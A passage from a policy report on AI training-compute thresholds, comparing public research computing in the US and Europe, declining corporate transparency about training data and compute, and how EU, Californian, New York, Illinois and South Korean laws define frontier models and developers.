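To get time, a researcher at an American institution submits a proposal of under three pages. The work must have an AI component, the results must be open, and the project must use its allocation within 12 months. Reviewers assess proposals about once a month, and a committee then assigns the successful ones to machines and may grant less than requested. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on a request, but the machines' capacity limits projects in practice. A project with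 the whole of Vista for the full 12 months would reach about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, short of 10^25. All 1,360 chips together could pass 10^25 in about seven months, but they are spread across five sites and shared by hundreds of projects. The lowest threshold, 10^23, is realistic, since 100 of Vista's chips would reach it in about a month.

In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with its partner in Texas. NSF describes the centre as the operational backbone of a permanent national resource. The pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award pays for a portal, user support, training and coordination, but does not itself add chips. Those may come from elsewhere, as the Texas centre has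 planned a new NSF machine, Horizon, with about 4,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the full machine would need about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Universities can still get unequal amounts of computing from a shared resource. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the American category for those with the most research activity) used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems. Another NSF programme that allocates such time, ACCESS, is funded only until 2027.

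New York is one of two states with plans of their own. Its Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes funded with state and private money. The state's frontier-model law exempts the consortium. Its machines are at the University at Buffalo, and researchers at member institutions can apply to use them. The first system had about a hundred H100s, and the second, announced in 2025, was to have roughly 300 Blackwell chips. A machine of that size would take about four days to reach 10^23 FLOP and more than a year to reach 10^25.

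CalCompute, California's proposed public cloud for research, is still only a plan. The state's 2025 law on frontier models called for a consortium to design it and report by January 2027. In late 2026, a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened recommended funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, according to CalMatters. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supported funding it during his campaign. Until legislators provide the money, CalCompute cannot help a project reach any compute threshold.

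### Public machines in Europe

European researchers can apply for time on larger machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips whose GPUs are about as fast as H100s. It is the largest part of the British government's AI Research Resource, and researchers get time through competitive calls.

The European Union's "AI factories" combine public supercomputers with staff who help people use them. By October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 sites, whose machines vary greatly in size. The most powerful is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, with about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. The factories give priority to start-ups and small companies, while scientists apply through separate calls. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre runs Alps, which has the roughly 10,000 chips the Swiss respondent had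 in mind.

The table shows how long each machine would need if one project used the whole machine without interruption, again at 40 per cent utilisation. It includes Frontier, at Oak Ridge, which American academics can also apply to use.

| Machine | Chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista (US) | 608 | 5 days | 16 months | 13 years |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 13 hours | 53 days | 18 months |
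| Alps (Switzerland) | about 10,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| Frontier (US) | about 38,000 | 5 hours | 20 days | 7 months |
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Frontier has more chips than JUPITER, but each is slower. Frontier is also older and was built for science in general, so 40 per cent may be too high.

No project gets a whole national machine for months, because hundreds of other users are waiting. A more realistic award might be a tenth of Isambard-AI for three months, which gives about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well past the lowest threshold and about a sixth of the way to 10^25. To cross 10^25 in six months, a project would need nearly a third of Isambard-AI, a sixth of Alps or about 7 per cent of JUPITER. A government could decide to give one university project that much. To reach 10^26 in the same time, the project would need two-thirds of JUPITER,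 and even the whole of Alps or Isambard-AI would not be enough.

Switzerland has come closest. In September 2025 two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model they trained on Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63 per cent of the European threshold.

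## What happened to training data and publication?

The Swiss institutions that trained Apertus released its parameters, training data and training code, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes. Companies, which train the larger models, seldom release all three, and several now withhold details that they published a few years ago. Companies also have data that no university can collect.

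### Where the data comes from

Language models have been trained mostly on public web pages and datasets, and universities can still use both. Apertus was trained on almost as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, so a shortage of public text doesn't explain why it fell below the European threshold.

But that supply is limited. Some leading researchers say developers have already used up the good text on the web, a state they call "peak data". Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI projections that put the date between 2026 and 2032. Website owners are also trying to control who uses their pages. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes disputes over this in courts, in legislatures and at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. A website that blocks all crawlers (programs that copy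 pages in bulk) blocks universities as well as companies, but companies have other sources of data.

A company with a popular product collects data from its own users, including conversations, documents and videos that nobody else can see or legally copy. Google, for example, owns YouTube. The European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI, according to TRT World's *EU launches an antitrust probe into Google's data use for AI*. The Commission says that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them without payment, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. It has not yet reached a finding. The ban on rivals would presumably also apply to a university that wanted to train a video model.

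Companies also buy data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers license text from news publishers and online platforms, but little is known about what they pay. Of the 13 companies in the study, only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. Using material without a licence can be expensive, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit over books. Other suppliers, such as Turing and Mercor, sell data that people write to order, including examples that teach a model how to behave.

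Cleaning data costs money too. IBM estimated that its small model Granite 3 8B cost $10 million in total. Data processing accounted for $4 million of that, twice as much as the final pre-training run.

Models can also generate training data. Stanford HAI reports that mixing synthetic data with real data can make pre-training five to ten times faster at scale, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Models trained on synthetic data alone do well only when they are small or have a narrow task. For now, synthetic data saves compute but does not replace the text that is running out, and producing it requires a good model.

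All of this favours companies, but it is hard to say how much it adds to a model's ability. Ai2's success with OLMo suggests that choosing and cleaning data well matters too. Data ownership is also much harder to measure than chip ownership, because chip suppliers report their sales while AI developers rarely describe their data.

### What companies stopped publishing

In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open-source training code as with no training code. In 2025, Stanford HAI counted 80 of 95 notable models released without their training code and only 4 with open-source code. The rest had restricted licences or an unclear status. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95, was an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers.

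OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported parameter count has stayed near one trillion for three years, probably mostly because companies disclose less.

Wan and colleagues measure this kind of disclosure across companies. Their index, which started in 2023, asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and gives a point for each satisfactory answer:

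- 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as the sources of its data, the compute of the final training run and the cost.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its design, its abilities, its risks and how the company released it.
- 36 cover what happens afterwards, for example who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

A high score means that a company discloses a lot, even if the information is unflattering. A company can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Two team members score every answer separately, and the company can then contest the result. The index leaves out universities and non-profit organisations, so it cannot show whether they are more open.

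The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but that overstates the change. The team replaced or rewrote most of the questions, made some of them stricter and kept only 9 unchanged. It also scored a different set of companies, including four that were not in the 2024 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) and averaged about 21.

A fairer comparison uses the published figures for only the eight companies that appear in both years. Their average fell by about 6 points, from 53 to 47. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The average for the other six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) fell from about 50 to 35, mostly because Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

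Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it wrote its own report for the index in 2024, while the index team had to compile one from public documents in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they disclose information that outsiders couldn't find. The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025.

The best evidence of a real decline is therefore in what the same company disclosed about the same subject in both years.

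| Company | Subject | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 A100 chips | Type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number of chips |

Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the decline, so the examples cannot show how common it is. Meta's change is also less of a loss than it looks, because total chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute than the number of chips, which can't be used for this without the length of the run.

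Companies disclose least about training data and compute, the two things that universities most lack. On average they earned 15 per cent of the points for describing their training data and 26 per cent of the points for compute. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run took. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about it.

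### Why companies publish, and why they hold back

Companies still publish many research papers, but they release their code less often than universities do. Besiroglu and colleagues took a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that presented a new model, 69 of them with released code. The release rate was 81 per cent for papers with only academic authors, and they estimated with a statistical model that it was about 32 percentage points lower for papers with only industry authors.

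The sample has only 94 papers, and the margin of error allows a gap anywhere from 2 to 60 points. The papers run only to 2021, before the leading labs turned most sharply towards secrecy, and code release in the sample was becoming more common at that time. The sample also leaves out work that companies chose not to submit to a conference, so it probably understates how much they keep to themselves.

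A company has several reasons to publish. Papers attract researchers, who want other scientists to know their work, and they show investors and customers that the company is technically strong. Publishing an idea can also stop a competitor from patenting it. When a company releases a whole model, outsiders find its faults for free, new employees arrive already knowing the company's tools, and the model may become a standard that others build on.

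Companies withhold training details mainly to keep them from competitors. In its answers to the index, Google said that a FLOP figure combined with the number of parameters, the design and a summary of the data could reveal how it builds its models and could help attackers. It also warned that someone who knew its data sources could plant harmful text in them. Anthropic gave the same short statement about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 questions. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits make it risky to list what a model was trained on, a reason companies are less likely to give.

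Some of these reasons are more convincing than others. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, so a company can share this information and stay in business. But the secrets of a $10 million model are worth far less than those of a leading one, and IBM sells to businesses that ask what went into a model before they buy. Google's security argument is stronger for data sources than for compute. An attacker could use a list of crawled websites to choose where to plant text, but it is hard to see what an attacker would do with a FLOP count alone.

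Companies also decide what their own researchers may say. Besiroglu and colleagues point to a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, which reportedly led to one co-author losing a job at Google. One case cannot show how often companies block critical papers, and blocked papers are hard to count. It does support the narrower point that a tenured professor can publish such criticism at less personal risk.

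### What academics depend on

Researchers who cannot train a leading model have to study someone else's. Open-weight models give them the most freedom, because they can download these models and run, examine and retrain them on their own chips. According to Mozilla, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so researchers who use them are not far behind what the public can buy.

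But an open-weight model usually comes without a full account of its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. Researchers can measure what such a model does but can rarely trace a behaviour to the text that caused it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, yet all three scored in the bottom half of the transparency index.

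The supply of open-weight models also depends on commercial decisions. Mistral's flagship model was open-weight in the 2024 index and closed in the 2025 one. A laboratory that had built its research on Mistral's best model would have had to keep using an older model or switch to the API.

Researchers can use the strongest public models through an API without chips of their own, but they see only the answers. The company can also change the model behind the API, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions.

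Access costs money too, and five of the 13 companies disclosed that they give credits to outside researchers. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific research groups.

Free access can still go unused. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, defines an "authorization gap" as the time between a company granting access and the researcher's university permitting its use. From 15 programmes for academics, she kept the 10 that met her criteria, such as being open to applications. Six belonged to AI companies, one was the NAIRR pilot, and universities or university groups ran the other three. She then had an AI model code each programme's published terms in two separate runs.

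Lavinda had expected to find hidden conditions of entry, and she found only three across all ten programmes. Nine of the ten stated who could apply. The terms were much vaguer about what happened afterwards:

- Six programmes did not state how long access lasted.
- Between five and seven, depending on the run, did not state who was responsible for how people used it.
- Seven reported nothing about whether researchers used the access or what came of it.
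- In eight or nine, the terms did not clearly establish that a researcher could start work without further approval from the university.

The last figure is the least reliable because it includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear, and because the two runs gave the same detailed classification on this point for only five of the ten programmes.

She also followed her own case. Anthropic had granted her a workspace with 25 seats, which she wanted supervised students to use with public scientific data. Her university's policy required staff to ask the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and she did. After 18 days she had received only an automatic ticket number, and the university still had not answered when she published the paper.

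This is one case, told by the applicant, so it cannot show how common such delays are, and 18 days is not long for a university. But the cause had nothing to do with companies or chips. Anthropic could count the seats as granted while no student had permission to use one. Universities that already have contracts and review procedures for AI tools will probably turn the same award into research faster, and they are likely to be richer. The remedy is cheap compared with a supercomputer. Lavinda suggests that universities publish who decides, what evidence they need and how long an answer should take, and that programmes record how many awards lead to actual use.

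### Who can check what a developer says

A compute threshold depends on how much compute the developer used in training, which few companies publish. Outsiders can estimate it, with wide margins of error, but they have less and less information to work from. The test results meant to guide any further duties are also hard to check. Only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index reported the results of risk tests when they released their model, and only IBM published enough for someone else to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions may score higher than its ability warrants.

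The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, above or below 10^25 FLOP, to publish a summary of its training content. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues reported that four of the five summaries they had reviewed passed. The summary for Apertus scored highest, and Microsoft's, for its Phi model, was the only one to fail. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. A university consortium made Apertus, so the work of writing a good summary is evidently not what stops companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars from publishing one.

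Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, and others went to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports more than 30 companies in the second group, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both groups, so the second may be smaller. The Commission did not name any of the companies.

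The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would do little for anyone outside the Commission, because the act requires few public disclosures from model developers apart from the summary. The code of practice that many large developers have signed only encourages them to consider publishing what they document for the regulator. If a company miscounted its compute and the AI Office accepted the figure, hardly anyone outside the company would have the information to notice.

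## Which laws use compute thresholds, and how do they define a developer?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with compute thresholds. The US federal government also had one, in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. A law has to define which computing counts and who must report it before anyone can check a developer's compute figure.

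In Europe the threshold creates a presumption about a model, which the developer can contest. In the three American states it is part of the definition of a frontier model. A developer whose model exceeds it has no procedure for arguing that the model is harmless, and the heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue. In South Korea the threshold is one of several conditions.

| Law | Threshold | Computing that counts | Who has the duties | Status in December 2026 |
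|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, plus a test of what the model generates (an indication only) | All work meant to improve the model before release | Providers that place the model on the EU market | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | As above | As above | As above |
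| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California | Starts in January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
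| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | Cumulative training compute | AI businesses | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not defined | Companies developing such models | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The European Union

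The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules describes the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere and can offer the model through an API, a download or a product that contains it. The rules can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

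The act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission decided that it could not list every qualifying ability, and it wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. Training compute suits this purpose because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure.

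The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because the act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and developers use roughly that much compute to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. That is slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so many billion-parameter models will be below the threshold. GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times the threshold.

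The guidelines allow exceptions to this indication in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech can generate text and is above the threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the criteria because it doesn't generate language or images from text. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

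Providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation for the regulator
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, does not have to prepare the documentation or appoint the representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption ends if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

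That classification is for models at least as capable as the most advanced models. The act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is this capable. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans its compute in advance, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, may therefore have to notify the Commission before training starts.

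With the notification, the provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that suspends compliance while waiting takes a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel.

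The extra duties are to evaluate the model (including tests in which people try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

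The EU amended the act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendments published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, shows changes to many articles but none to Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and model providers' duties. The amendments mostly postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, and simplify paperwork for smaller companies.

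#### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model becomes a provider itself if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, explains that the one-third test applies only to companies other than the original provider. If the original provider continues to train its model, the result is still the same model, and the new compute counts toward its total.

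For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify this model without becoming a provider, but if it used the same compute to train a model from scratch, that model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed limits of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for all others. These limits apply when a company doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, which may happen quite often because few developers publish that number. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about a quarter of the limit calculated from Meta's published compute.

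The modifier's duties as the new provider also depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law applies to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations presumably stops developers from avoiding the law by switching number formats.

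California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, but neither California nor the EU followed that advice. The EU also counts the compute used to make artificial training data, which California's text does not mention. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model to the EU and California.

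A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company can therefore become one on the first day of a training run. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little does not.

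All frontier developers have three main duties to the public and the state. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

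Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased parameters from theft. The company must summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

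The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to have safety measures in place before training, and to pay for yearly audits. Its penalties for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of a model's compute cost, or $12.5 million for a model that cost $125 million to train. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

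#### Who is the developer of a modified model?

The law is less clear about a company that retrains another company's model. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company retrains it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used". Neither company has used 10^26 operations, so on that reading neither is a frontier developer.

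A court might instead count the original run towards the second company's total. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law, which uses the same definition.

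In the EU, the first company in the same example is already a provider with systemic-risk duties, because 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the European threshold. The second does not become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original training compute.

#### The yearly review

California's legislators expected their definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments for the first review until the end of May 2026.

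The law says the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as input from academics, companies and the open-source community. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These three criteria resemble Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute, so a replacement based on testing a model's abilities would be at a disadvantage.

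The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and under the final version of the bill only the Legislature can make them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change them by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The Legislature recorded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law. In the EU, the Commission itself must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary.

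### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original article with one that mostly copies California's law, including its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

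The first version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning models trained on its outputs. A large developer was one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The $5 million figure could matter only for distilled models, since any other frontier model already cost more than $100 million.

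The amendments changed the law's reach in several directions at once:

- Without the cost test, more models qualify. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so the first version would not have covered it. The new version does, and will continue to do so as computing becomes cheaper.
- Without the rule on distillation, fewer models qualify. A distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, and distillation usually takes far less.
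- With revenue in place of spending, the upper tier has different members. A research company that spends heavily on computing but earns little has left it.

Legislators also weakened the duties. They removed the first version's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its requirement for yearly independent audits, and the protections for whistleblowers. They cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, so a company now faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

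New York's amended RAISE Act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two laws. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can add reporting requirements by regulation, which California's emergency-services office cannot do.

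New York's law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but most widely available models would meet that test. California's law has no such explicit limit. Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore apply outside the state, while Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not. Of the three states, only New York exempts academic research by its universities.

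### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same compute threshold as California's law, counts compute the same way and uses the same revenue test. Its definition of a frontier developer is shorter, omitting California's phrase about the computing power that a person has used or intends to use. That may make it easier to argue that the law covers a company that pushes someone else's model over the threshold, though no court has ruled on the question.

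The law takes effect in stages. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year, rather than every two years as in New York. The whistleblower protections also start then. The duty to have a published safety framework starts in January 2028.

The yearly independent audit that New York dropped also begins then or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference among the three laws. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents and must employ or contract with people who understand frontier-model safety. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The company must publish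 the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks whether a company has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. Auditors can see internal documents, so they might also find a wrong compute figure. But only companies that accept that the law covers them hire auditors, so an audit would not catch a developer that mistakenly puts itself below 10^26 operations.

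Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because companies will rarely build separate models for different states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could still override state AI laws, as the White House was urging it to do in March 2026.

### South Korea and the revoked federal order

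South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The safety duties apply only to systems that reach this threshold, use the most advanced technology of their time, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

An AI business responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The two added conditions make the Korean rule the narrowest of those in force, because they require a judgment about technology and risk before any duty applies. They also weaken one of the main advantages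 of a plain compute threshold, which is that a company can know in advance whether it is covered.

The American 10^26 figure came from Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to require companies to report to the government on powerful models they were training, including how they protected the parameters and how the models performed in safety tests. The order set the figure as an interim measure until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions.

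The 2023 US executive order on AI had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a dangerous organism even though they take far less compute to train than a chatbot. It also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The state laws kept the order's 10^26 threshold but dropped the biological and hardware ones. Because they apply only to foundation models trained on broad data, they probably don't cover a specialised biology model, however much compute is used to train it.

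### Duties on a developer and duties on a model

European law sets a provider's duties separately for each model. A provider with one model above 10^25 FLOP and ten below it has the extra duties for that one model, and the basic duties for any of the others that are general-purpose. The classification doesn't depend on revenue, so a non-profit with a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same list of duties as Google.

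Under the state laws, training one frontier model makes someone a frontier developer, and revenue determines whether they are a large one. The revenue test is an entity-based trigger because it selects by a trait of the organisation, but it applies only to companies that have passed the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws.

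The framework, the quarterly summaries of internal risk, New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements and the Illinois audit are duties of the company as a whole, and apply even in a year when it releases nothing. The transparency report covers a single model and is due only when the company makes that model available to others. A large developer therefore needs no transparency report for a frontier model it keeps for its own staff, but it must include that model's risks in its quarterly summaries. In the EU, most duties depend on placing the model on the market, though the Commission reads that phrase broadly enough to include some internal uses.

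Nearly all the company-wide duties still concern only frontier models. If a large frontier developer distils its best model into a small one using 10^24 operations and sells that, it does not have to cover the small model in its framework or publish a transparency report for it. In the EU, the small model would normally count as general-purpose, so the developer would have to provide documentation and a training summary. The Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk if it were capable enough.

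A company's duties under the state laws can also change while its model stays the same. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it enters the upper tier on 1 January 2028, and it can leave that tier if its revenue later falls. A takeover can move a company into the upper tier too, because the revenue of affiliates counts.

The revenue threshold also affects enforcement. New York's main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and an earlier version of the Illinois bill had the same wording. Smaller frontier developers in New York must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they do not face those penalties if they fail to.

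## Do the thresholds reach universities?

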